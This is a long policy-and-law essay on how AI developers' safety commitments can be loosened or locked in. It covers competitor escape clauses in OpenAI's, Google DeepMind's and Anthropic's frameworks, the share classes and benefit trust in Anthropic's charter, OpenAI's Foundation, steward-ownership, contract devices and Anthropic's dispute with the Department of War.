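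OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, summarized the clause as "we may adjust our requirements", which drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). The full clause is stricter than that phrase suggests, and OpenAI can't invoke it based only on a prediction about a rival. But it is broader than the announcement in one respect, because an unreleased model can count.

The public acknowledgement requirement gives OpenAI some reason not to invoke the clause, but the company may be able to avoid the requirement. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary deployment, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". The group could therefore give weight to a rival's weak safeguards without invoking the clause or meeting its conditions. A drafter should allow comparisons with competitors only through the escape clause. OpenAI's Frontier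 Governance Framework has no equivalent clause, so using this one wouldn't release the company from its commitments there.

Google DeepMind has no separate escape clause but considers competitors in its normal decisions, reasoning that if similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It can also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what others apply to similar models. For models that could fully automate AI research, it recommends a much higher security level but says the whole field must adopt it. Because none of this counts as an exception, the company has no exception to declare. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary published on Substack, considers the new version an improvement but notes that it still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

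Anthropic has gone further and reversed the default, because it concluded that it could not promise to pause alone. It now promises to delay only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close behind, or "strong evidence" that every comparable competitor can contain the risk. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

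Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless or secretive, which may be the most likely situation. It says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its promise doesn't cover, but that leaves the decision to management. A company that is unsure about its rivals would remain bound under an escape clause, but not under Anthropic's appendix. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

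Other frameworks define thresholds that depend partly on what competitors release. Under Meta's 2025 framework, for instance, a model crossed the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a rival's release could move a model below the threshold without any decision by Meta.

| Rule | What releases the promise-maker | Who judges | What it must publish | Other limits |
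|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival's dangerous model lacks comparable safeguards | OpenAI | An acknowledgement and supporting information | Must stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | Similar models have weaker safeguards | An internal "governance function" | No announcement required for the comparison | Remaining risk must be "acceptable" |
| Anthropic | It lacks the evidence that would require a delay | Anthropic, with board and trustee approval in some cases | An analysis of rivals in some cases | May still choose to pause |
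| WTO import safeguards | Rising imports seriously injure an industry | The government, subject to outside dispute rulings | An investigation report | Time limits and possible retaliation |

If Anthropic finds that industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals, it must publish its analysis of them. The analysis must cover the benefits of proceeding and what the company has done to press for regulation. This makes some decisions visible, but the appendix doesn't require Anthropic to announce when it stops believing it has a significant lead, even though that change ends its main promise to delay.

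None of the three developers lets an outsider decide whether the competitive condition is met. Their rules also let the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. Suppose two developers protect their models at level 8 on a ten-point scale and a third releases a similar model at level 2. If the first two need only match or slightly exceed the third, both can lower their protection to about level 2. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent some of this, but each company can argue that it adds little to a danger that already exists.

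A stronger clause might read: "We may suspend this commitment for 90 days if an outside reviewer confirms that a competitor has released a model above the same threshold with weaker safeguards. We will publish the reviewer's finding first, and our safeguards will not fall below the minimum listed here." A reviewer can test a released model's resistance to misuse but can't inspect a secret one, so a developer that only suspects a rival is ahead would still be bound. Some developers would refuse the clause because of this drawback.

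The company could also give up a share of the model's revenue for as long as the suspension lasts. A percentage has the advantage that the company gives up more when the commercial temptation is greater. But if the share were close to 100 percent, the company would probably do better to repeal or break the commitment, as in the trade model when using the clause costs 8.

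## Charters, trusts and foundations as locks on a company's mission

A developer can always repeal a promise in a policy its own board controls. Anthropic and OpenAI have written their broad purpose into their corporate charters, which are harder to change, and each has given an outside body power over who sits on its board. Both companies designed these structures to protect a mission, but a board can loosen a red line while sincerely believing that this serves the mission.

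### What a public benefit charter requires

Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

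The duty leaves directors wide discretion. Under Delaware's statute, a balancing decision is lawful if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice that someone of sound judgment would approve. If a board dropped a pause commitment because it concluded that humanity is better off with a careful company staying at the frontier, a court would almost certainly accept the decision.

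Anthropic's charter mostly permits directors to forgo profit. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that its directors could not properly refuse, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price. Similarly, Anthropic's directors can delay a model at shareholders' expense, but the charter doesn't specify when they must.

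Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. They must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which many funds could afford. But someone harmed by a model has no claim under this provision, and shareholders who sue will usually have bought their shares to make money.

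Delaware has also made the status easier to drop. When it created public benefit corporations in 2013, an existing company needed the votes of 90 percent of its shares to become one, and two-thirds to stop being one. The legislature cut the threshold for becoming one to two-thirds in 2015 and removed both requirements in 2020. A company can now adopt or abandon the status with a board resolution and a majority of the outstanding voting shares, unless its charter requires more. The 2020 change was meant to attract companies already on the stock market, and the software developer Veeva Systems converted in 2021. A drafter who wants the old two-thirds protection now has to write it into the charter.

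xAI shows how quietly a company can leave. Musk's company registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the form. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, more than a year before the public found out. Nobody outside the company had a chance to object, and a customer or employee who had relied on the status would have had no reason to check the state's records.

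### Who votes on what at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after an offering that raised about $78.8 billion for the company, according to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026). Investors received very little control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock, two of which consist of a single share.

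| Class | Holder | Votes | What ends the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most directors, with a restriction on one seat | No expiry date |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of general shareholder votes | Fewer than three founders remain in that company for 90 days |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total while Class F exists | No expiry date |
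| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | A holder who joins a competitor loses the stock |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Shares generally become Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

The trust and the founders need each other's cooperation more than the table suggests. As Ortutay explains, the trust elects three of the seven directors directly. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders control those elections with their 50.1 percent. The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that person's appointment or removal. The founders are likely to control the committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that one of them, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, already sits on it, as a Nasdaq exemption for controlled companies allows.

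The trust can count on three votes, and an ordinary board decision takes four. If the trust's three directors opposed a looser safety framework and the other three supported it, the seventh director would decide. Both sides must agree to appoint or remove that director, which is a reasonable way to choose a tiebreaker.

If the chief executive can still break ties, as he could under the pre-listing charter that loops described, the founders' side would win any three-to-three split while the seventh seat was vacant. The founders' side could also keep the seat vacant, because it controls a committee that can refuse every nominee. A rule that a tied vote cannot loosen a safety commitment would help, and requiring five votes to loosen one would let the trust's three directors block the change by themselves.

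The trustees can't give these directors orders. According to Anthropic's filing, as reported by Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so it influences the company by choosing directors and giving advice. Gadinis points out that trustees who disagree with the board would have to remove directors, which takes effort, and might not be able to remove a majority. They are unlikely to try this over one disputed threshold.

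The founders' power doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Before the offering, Dario Amodei reportedly held about 2 percent, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and the special share will let them keep control afterwards. If most of them can't agree on how to vote it, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public investors would decide the questions that divide the founders.

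Once the Class F share ends, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms. Ordinary shareholders will gain control of the seats that the founders used to fill, but replacing everyone in them will take several annual meetings. The trust's share will continue, so the trust's position could well become stronger after the founders leave.

Employees have the most specialised vote. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described it in September as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, and Popular AI's account of the filing refers to "specified protections". Staff know the models better than any trustee does, so it would be sensible to let them vote on loosening a red line too. But they also own ordinary shares, and a delayed launch would cost many of them money. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest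 on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that anyone who joins a rival loses this voting stock. The rule keeps competitors out of the vote, but it also removes people who left because they disagreed.

None of these share classes fixes the content of a safety commitment. The board still approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the trust, so the structure protects how the people who may loosen a red line are chosen. The founders' letter to investors doesn't fix that content either. Vonk reports that the founders reserve the option to move more slowly for safety, even if this puts them at a competitive disadvantage. The option is useful when shareholders want faster growth, but the founders would break no promise by not using it.

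The older charter came closest to a specific safeguard. According to loops, it entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. This helps with transfers, which amendment rules usually don't cover. But notice doesn't give the trust a veto, and the trust would still have to act through its directors.

### What it takes to change the trust

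For three years, outsiders had to guess how secure the trust was. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, described three ways to amend it. One was a "failsafe" that let a supermajority of shareholders amend it without the trustees, with the required majority rising over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that nobody could judge the failsafe without knowing the size of that majority, and that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might be able to reach it. Four days before the prospectus appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

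Anthropic has now filed the trust agreement as Exhibit 99.1 to its registration statement, and that exhibit, rather than earlier descriptions, governs what it takes to amend or end the trust. Reports from before the listing put the shareholders' threshold at 85 percent of voting power. Anyone checking that figure against the exhibit should also check which shares count, because that determines who can block a change. The table assumes 85 percent of all eligible votes.

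| | If the founders' special share counts | If only Class A shares count |
|---|---|---|
| Can the founders block a change alone? | Yes, with 50.1 percent | Only if they own more than 15 percent of Class A |
| Share of Class A that could block it without them | Just over 30 percent | Just over 15 percent |
| Share of Class A that must support it if the founders agree | About 70 percent | 85 percent, including the founders' own shares |

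On the first reading, the trust is safe from everyone except the founders and a large majority of investors acting together. On the second, the founders' position is uncertain. Lichtenberg reports that they each own about 240 million Class A shares, roughly 1.7 billion in total, which is more than 15 percent of the class if it has fewer than about 11 billion shares. Judging by the size of its charitable fund, Anthropic has around 17 billion shares of all kinds, and a large part of them carry no vote, so the founders are probably close to the 15 percent threshold. According to Rijo, the chief executive also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies, which may put the founders above it.

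Amazon and Google could neither force a change nor block one, since they hold non-voting stock. This largely resolves the 2023 objection. But their shares gain votes when an unaffiliated investor buys them, so a large sale would increase the number of voting shares and might create a new shareholder able to block changes. Large fund managers could matter too, because the three largest together hold around a fifth of the shares in most big American companies, which would be enough for a veto on the second reading. Small investors who never vote would have the same effect as opponents.

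Whatever the threshold is, it protects the trust only against shareholders. The trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, can weaken the trust by choosing compliant directors. Two of the four current trustees, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, joined between June and October 2026, and a fifth seat is vacant. A few appointments could therefore change the trustees' collective outlook without any amendment. The charter in force before the listing did at least prevent shareholders from converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares without the trust's consent.

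Few outsiders can enforce the trust agreement. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that investors must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant voting power for a year before suing, and keep that stake throughout the case. The calculation excludes the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own. If the eligible shares make up half of Anthropic's valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, a 10 percent stake would cost about $75 billion. Someone who first invested at the listing can't qualify before November 2027. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement, but they are the parties most likely to have agreed to whatever an outsider wants to challenge.

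### OpenAI's board crisis and its new Foundation

OpenAI's simpler structure faced a test in November 2023. A nonprofit board controlled the whole company, and most of its directors had no financial stake in it. On November 17, four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

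OpenAI's directors had the formal power to remove the chief executive, but they gave staff almost no explanation, and employees stood to lose a planned sale of their shares. No red line was at stake either. OpenAI's summary of a later review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how staff would react if directors blocked a dangerous release and explained why. It better supports the view that dismissing a chief executive is a clumsy way for a board to enforce anything. Employees would give up much less by complying with an order to hold back one model, since they could keep both their jobs and their boss.

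In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the equity and the power to appoint and remove every director. Its control over the board is more complete than the Anthropic trust's, because founders don't elect any of the directors and no committee can veto a nominee.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, had reviewed the change and agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments from OpenAI. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's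 board. OpenAI also agreed to give the attorneys general advance notice of significant governance changes.

The committee's power to stop a release protects red lines better than anything in Anthropic's charter. If OpenAI's leadership raised a threshold in the Preparedness Framework and then prepared to release a model that the old wording would have blocked, the committee could still stop that model without reversing the amendment. But it could also approve the model, because the undertakings preserve its authority to block releases but don't freeze any threshold or promise.

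That body's independence depends on who its members are. When OpenAI completed the restructuring, everyone on the company's board also sat on the Foundation's board, and only Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, sat on the Foundation's board alone. The undertakings required a second Foundation-only director within a year. Directors are unlikely to overrule a strategy they have just approved on the other board, so the Foundation's board adds little protection until more of its members don't also sit on the company's.

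OpenAI's rule that directors must disregard profit on safety questions is stricter than Anthropic's balancing duty, but it also depends on directors' motives. A director who wants to match a rival's release can argue that the mission requires a careful company to stay in the lead. The more important difference is that OpenAI has an outside enforcer. An attorney general can investigate without buying shares, doesn't profit from the release, and presumably has to agree before OpenAI can drop an undertaking. The two attorneys general are elected politicians with many other duties, so they will probably act only on a clear breach.

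### Steward-ownership and industrial foundations

European companies have far more experience with steward-ownership, in which a foundation or stewards bound to the company's purpose hold voting control and can't sell it for personal gain. At the German manufacturer Bosch, a charitable foundation owns about 94 percent of the capital but has no votes, while a trust company run by senior figures from business holds about 93 percent of the votes and almost none of the capital. Patagonia, the American clothing company, adopted a similar split in 2022. A purpose trust received all the voting stock, which made up about 2 percent of the shares, and an environmental nonprofit received the rest.

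Smaller companies often use a veto share instead. The stewards keep nearly all the votes and run the business, while an independent foundation holds perhaps 1 percent and can block only a short list of changes, such as selling the company or removing the steward-ownership rules. Because the foundation doesn't choose directors or products, it needs little expertise and has few opportunities to interfere.

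These structures last. The Carl Zeiss Foundation dates from 1889, and its statute still bars it from selling its shares in the optics company. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish companies owned by foundations kept the same owners longer than other companies did, replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Earlier Danish studies found that foundation-owned companies' financial results were no worse.

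The comparison isn't quite fair, because founders tend to give foundations companies that are already successful, and none of these companies was spending as fast as an AI developer. A foundation that can't sell its controlling shares has to keep its majority of the votes while the company raises money, and Anthropic raised more in one offering than most foundation-owned companies are worth. Anthropic's use of shares with votes but no economic rights is one way around that problem.

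Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 Danish companies owned by foundations. Companies tended to perform better when they had more "managerial distance", meaning that the foundation's board was more separate from the company's. The study measured financial performance, so the result doesn't directly apply to safety, but it gives some support to the worry about OpenAI's overlapping boards.

A foundation that keeps control of a company for a century may still change direction in a week. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 77 percent of the votes in the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. In October 2025, the Foundation forced out the company's chair and six other directors because it thought the company was responding too slowly to losing ground in the weight-loss drug market. The Foundation's own chair took over. It acted to improve the business, but nothing in its structure would have stopped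 it from loosening a safety rule just as quickly.

A founder can write firmer commitments, as the physicist Ernst Abbe did at Zeiss. He put specific promises to employees into the foundation's 1896 statute, including a limit on executives' pay of ten times the average worker's earnings. Anyone could check whether the company was keeping that promise, which is much harder with a duty to benefit humanity.

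### Ben & Jerry's and the case against guardians

The best-known fight over a mission guardian is between Unilever and the independent board of Ben & Jerry's. The merger agreement set up the board when Unilever bought the company in 2000, and gave it primary responsibility for the brand's social mission. Unilever kept control of finances and operations. The arrangement worked tolerably for two decades, until the board announced in 2021 that the company would stop selling in the occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states sold their investments in Unilever or threatened to. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling in the territories. The board sued, failed to get an emergency order, and settled.

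In 2024 it sued again, accusing Unilever of suppressing its statements about Gaza. In late 2025 the brand's new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, said that the board's chair no longer met the criteria for serving. The company also introduced a nine-year term limit that ruled out other long-serving members.

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben and Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) took this dispute as a warning for AI companies. Guardians of a broad mission who have no money in the company lose nothing when a decision costs it billions. They may use the mission to pursue their own politics, and if they choose their own successors, nobody can correct them. Investors who expect this will demand higher returns or insist on a way to override the guardians. In an AI company, the guardians might also gain influence over an extremely powerful technology without answering to voters or shareholders.

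Defenders answer that directors with a large financial stake are the people a red line most needs to restrain. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company set out to insulate its trustees from financial interest so that they could weigh the public's interests alongside shareholders'. The Danish evidence suggests that owners without a profit motive needn't ruin a business. The Ben & Jerry's case can be read the other way, since its guardians mostly lost to a parent company that controlled the assets and eventually decided who was fit to be a guardian.

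Both readings are partly right. The Ben & Jerry's board had a mandate broad enough to start a dispute over foreign policy but too little power to win it. "The long-term benefit of humanity" is a far broader mandate than an ice cream brand's social mission, so an AI company's guardians could disagree with management about almost anything. A guardian with a veto over a few listed changes has less room to act on personal politics, and investors can estimate what the veto might cost them. The narrow veto share is therefore a better model for protecting a red line than a general power to choose directors, though a company may want both.

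### Writing a red line into the charter

Delaware law allows a charter to limit what a company and its directors may do, and a shareholder can ask a court to stop the company from exceeding its powers. A charter can also require one class of stock to consent separately to an amendment. A developer could combine these provisions in an article such as this:

"The company will not deploy a model that gives substantial help with mass-casualty weapons until an independent tester has cleared its safeguards. No amendment, merger, conversion or transfer of the model may avoid this article without the separate consent of the Class T shareholder."

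Under this arrangement, the trust would protect a particular promise as well as the choice of directors. At Anthropic, the need for the trust's consent would be the main safeguard, because the founders alone can supply a bare majority of general votes. The trust could not use the article to dictate strategy, and shareholders would know in advance which decision they had given up.

The drawback is delay, because a listed company needs a board resolution, a formal notice and a shareholder meeting to correct its charter, which can take months. If the independent tester closed down, the company might have to hold back a harmless model until shareholders voted, so the article should let the trust name a replacement. Test methods and numerical thresholds should stay in the safety framework, but the article should require the trust's consent to any change in the definitions the article relies on,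 such as what counts as "substantial help".

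## Putting a red line into a contract

A contract can give an outsider a veto over changes to a red line. If a developer promises a customer in a contract that it won't release a certain kind of model, it needs the customer's consent to change that clause, and the customer can sue if the developer breaks it. A charter amendment may also require consent from shareholders or a trust, but they are part of the company's own governance.

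A published policy rarely gives anyone a right to enforce it. In American law, a promise usually becomes binding when someone gives something in exchange for it, and a developer that posts a safety framework online asks for nothing in return. Courts sometimes make an exception to protect people who reasonably relied on a promise, but reasonable reliance is hard to claim when the developer calls its framework a living document.

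Employees have a somewhat better claim, because courts often treat workplace policies as part of the employment contract. But in 2000 California's Supreme Court held that an employer may end an open-ended policy after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and does not interfere with vested benefits. The case concerned Pacific Bell, which had promised its managers job security as long as its business plan did not materially change, and later withdrew the promise.

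### When both sides want to drop the promise

Suppose a developer has promised a hospital chain that it will not release any model above a danger threshold until an outside tester has cleared it. Releasing one model early would earn the developer $300 million, but it would cost the hospital chain about $2 million in added risk and everyone else an expected $1 billion. The developer can get out of the promise by offering the chain a $5 million discount for a waiver, which would leave both of them better off.

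Jolls (1997) argued in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments* that parties may be better off if the law holds them to their original contract even when both later want to change it. For example, a software developer might quote a low price to win a job and then threaten to stop work unless the client pays more. If neither side could change the price, the developer would have less reason to underquote. Jolls was concerned with the parties' own welfare. The case for holding an AI developer to a red line is stronger, because most of the loss from a waiver falls on people who never signed the contract.

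Courts have been unreceptive to contract clauses that forbid amendment. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in 1919 that "Those who make a contract, may unmake it", and that a clause forbidding change can itself be changed. Davis (2006), in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts*, found no reported English or American case in which anyone had asked a court to enforce an outright ban on modifying a two-party contract. Courts are more willing to enforce a rule that changes must be in writing, but such a rule does little to stop two parties who both want the change.

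There is also a case for leaving contracts open to change. Choi and Triantis argue in *Designing Contract Modification* that the prospect of renegotiation can persuade parties to sign long-term contracts sooner, who might otherwise wait for a stronger bargaining position. Similarly, a developer might refuse to sign a red line that it could never renegotiate.

A more common weakness is a clause that lets one side change the terms alone. If a contract commits the developer to follow its safety policy "as updated from time to time", the developer has promised only to follow whatever the policy becomes. In 2009 a federal court in Texas refused to enforce an arbitration clause in Blockbuster's online terms because the company could rewrite those terms whenever it liked. The drafter should attach the full, dated text of the red line and its definitions to the contract.

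### Making a waiver harder to buy

A contract is harder to change when many counterparties must agree, as with government bonds. Bonds issued under New York law traditionally required every holder's consent to change the payment terms. This let a few investors hold out after Argentina's 2001 default, and the country did not settle with the main ones until 2016. Most new bonds now have collective action clauses, under which holders of a large majority of the debt, often 75 percent, can bind the rest. Governments adopted these clauses to make changes easier, but the terms are still harder to change than those of a contract between two parties.

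If 100 customers had the hospital chain's clause and 75 had to approve a waiver, buying enough votes at $2 million each would cost the developer at least $150 million, and it would still gain more than it paid. The price could also be much lower. Davis notes that the incentive to hold out largely disappears once a change no longer needs unanimous consent, and a customer who expects the waiver to pass anyway may sell its vote cheaply. The contract should therefore ban payments for consent, or at least require the developer to offer every customer the same terms. It should also exclude the votes of the developer's affiliates, as bond clauses usually exclude bonds the issuer controls, and cap the votes of any single customer.

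A contract can also give rights to someone who hasn't signed it. Under the *Restatement of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, the parties can create a duty to a third-party beneficiary that they can't alter without the beneficiary's consent. "The public" is too vague to be a safe choice, so the drafter should name an organisation, such as a biosecurity institute, and state that it can enforce the clause. Standard commercial contracts often deny rights to third parties, and the drafter would have to remove that wording.

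A single beneficiary or trustee may still sell its consent, as in Schelling's example of the house buyer's bet, so Davis suggests a trust with very many beneficiaries. If the parties modify the contract, whoever gains must pay that gain to the trust. The trustee cannot waive the payment, and every beneficiary would have to agree to give it up. If each consent costs $1,000 to obtain, getting it from more than 300,000 beneficiaries would wipe out the $300 million gain from the early release. The trust also pays the other party to the contract a share of what it recovers, so that party has a reason to report the change.

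Davis found no sign that anyone uses this device, and took that as evidence that few companies want contracts they can't change. The device also applies only to binding changes to the contract. If the developer breaks the promise and the hospital chain doesn't sue, the trust receives nothing. A trustee guarding a red line therefore needs its own right to enforce the promise, preferably by asking a court to stop the release.

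A deposit that the developer can lose if it breaches the contract could cover part of this gap. A deposit of D deters a breach that would earn g only if p × D exceeds g, where p is the chance that the developer loses the deposit after a breach. If the breach would earn $300 million and the chance of forfeiture is 60 percent, the deposit must exceed $500 million. American coal companies similarly post bonds before they start mining, and regulators can keep the money if the companies don't restore the land.

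Coal bonds are backed by statute, but courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty in a private contract if it is far above the other party's loss. Davis argues that his trust avoids this problem because one party's gain from a modification roughly equals the other's loss, as when a client agrees to pay more. That is much less true of a red line, since the developer gains $300 million and the hospital chain loses $2 million. It might be safer for the developer to pay the money into a trust at the start and get it back in instalments as an outside reviewer certifies compliance, though a court could still treat this as a penalty.

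A clause combining these devices might read: "The developer will not release a model covered by Schedule A until the named tester has cleared its safeguards. The trustee may enforce this clause in court. No amendment or waiver takes effect until the trustee has consented and published its reasons." The trustee needs its own funding and a fixed procedure for correcting mistakes in Schedule A.

### Which counterparties would refuse

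| Counterparty | Reason to refuse a waiver | Reason to grant one |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A dangerous release could harm them or their reputation | They want the better model, or a discount |
| Cloud suppliers | They could share the blame for a disaster | They earn more when the model is released, and some own shares in the developer |
| Insurers | They would pay for some of the harm | They can charge a higher premium, and their losses are capped |
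| Employees | Many joined because of the company's safety promises | Their shares may gain value from a launch |
| Governments | They answer to the people at risk | They may want the capability themselves |
| Rival developers | A waiver helps a competitor | They may want the same waiver |

Among companies, insurers look like the best candidates to hold a developer to a red line by contract, because they lose money when things go wrong. But an insurer that covers only the first $500 million of damage has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion. Cloud suppliers have the most practical power, since they can switch off the developer's computers, but they probably have the weakest motive to use it.

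If employees at an AI developer bargained together, their collective agreement could stop managers from buying waivers of a red line one employee at a time. Davis describes how collective agreements in American sport limit what a player and a team can renegotiate between themselves. The National Basketball Association's 1999 agreement, for instance, barred them from renegotiating a salary downwards. Governments can enforce a promise without having a financial stake in it, as with OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general.

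Rivals have the strongest reason to watch each other, but a pact between them could be illegal. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between competitors to delay their products looks much like an agreement to limit supply. Good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Competitors can also cooperate to hold safety back. In 1969 the US government settled a case accusing the big carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls.

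Developers can share information about dangers or help an open standards body write tests with less antitrust risk, provided each decides for itself when to release a model. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, though a favourable answer doesn't stop private parties from suing for triple damages. Signing separate contracts with the same trustee doesn't remove the antitrust risk if the companies coordinated the terms. Developers would probably need legislation or a government order for a mutual pause.

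### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

The best-known test of a red line in a contract involved restrictions on a customer. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, on terms that prohibited using them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Department had agreed to these limits, so Anthropic could refuse to waive them.

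The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that in autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

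Anthropic refused. The president then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk and cancelled its contracts, according to the April court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026).

The courts have since disagreed about the punishment. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Department's exclusion of Claude under a different statute. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.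 Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

The Department couldn't rewrite the terms without Anthropic's consent. But a customer that can't get a waiver can leave, and Judge Lin noted that nobody disputed the Department's freedom to choose another supplier. So even a complete victory in court would protect Anthropic from punishment but wouldn't preserve the contract. Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the military faces operational uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. This concern is reasonable and will make governments reluctant to sign such clauses.

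Anthropic also had few ways to detect a breach. Judge Lin found that the limits were "purely contractual" because the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Department used Claude. And Anthropic had been able to give up its other restrictions without asking the people they might have protected.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department that February. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the contract allows "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI keeps the models in the cloud and runs its own safety systems, which it says let it verify that nobody crosses its red lines. In answers reproduced by the blogger drew337494, OpenAI also said that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. Fixing the date this way is useful for any red line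 that depends on outside rules, though the two parties could still agree to amend the contract.

Outsiders can't easily check such claims, because contracts are often confidential. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had offered no proof of its contractual limits. In September, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) revealed records showing that the military had wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the phrase was not in the final signed contract, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026). A red line in a secret contract can be easier to loosen unnoticed than one in a published policy, so the contract should require both parties to publish the clause and any waiver.

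### False claims and honest changes

Someone without a contract may still have a remedy if a developer lies about its policy. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. If a developer advertises that outside experts test every model before release but skips the tests, the claim is probably deceptive. But the developer can usually skip the tests without deceiving anyone if it first deletes the claim and tells its customers.

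The Commission has set one limit on such changes. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme, promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent. It later rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information it had already collected. The Commission challenged this as unfair, and the company settled in 2004. By analogy, a developer that uses a safety promise to sell year-long subscriptions might have to keep the promise until those subscriptions expire. This would work like a notice period, but the argument is untested for safety frameworks.

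Securities law protects investors in a similar way. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, its shareholders can sue over false statements that matter to the share price. Investors who bought shares in the offering can generally sue over falsehoods in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to mislead them, but investors suing for fraud over later statements must show intent or recklessness. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also bring charges. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the commission's charges that, after two fatal crashes, it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX.

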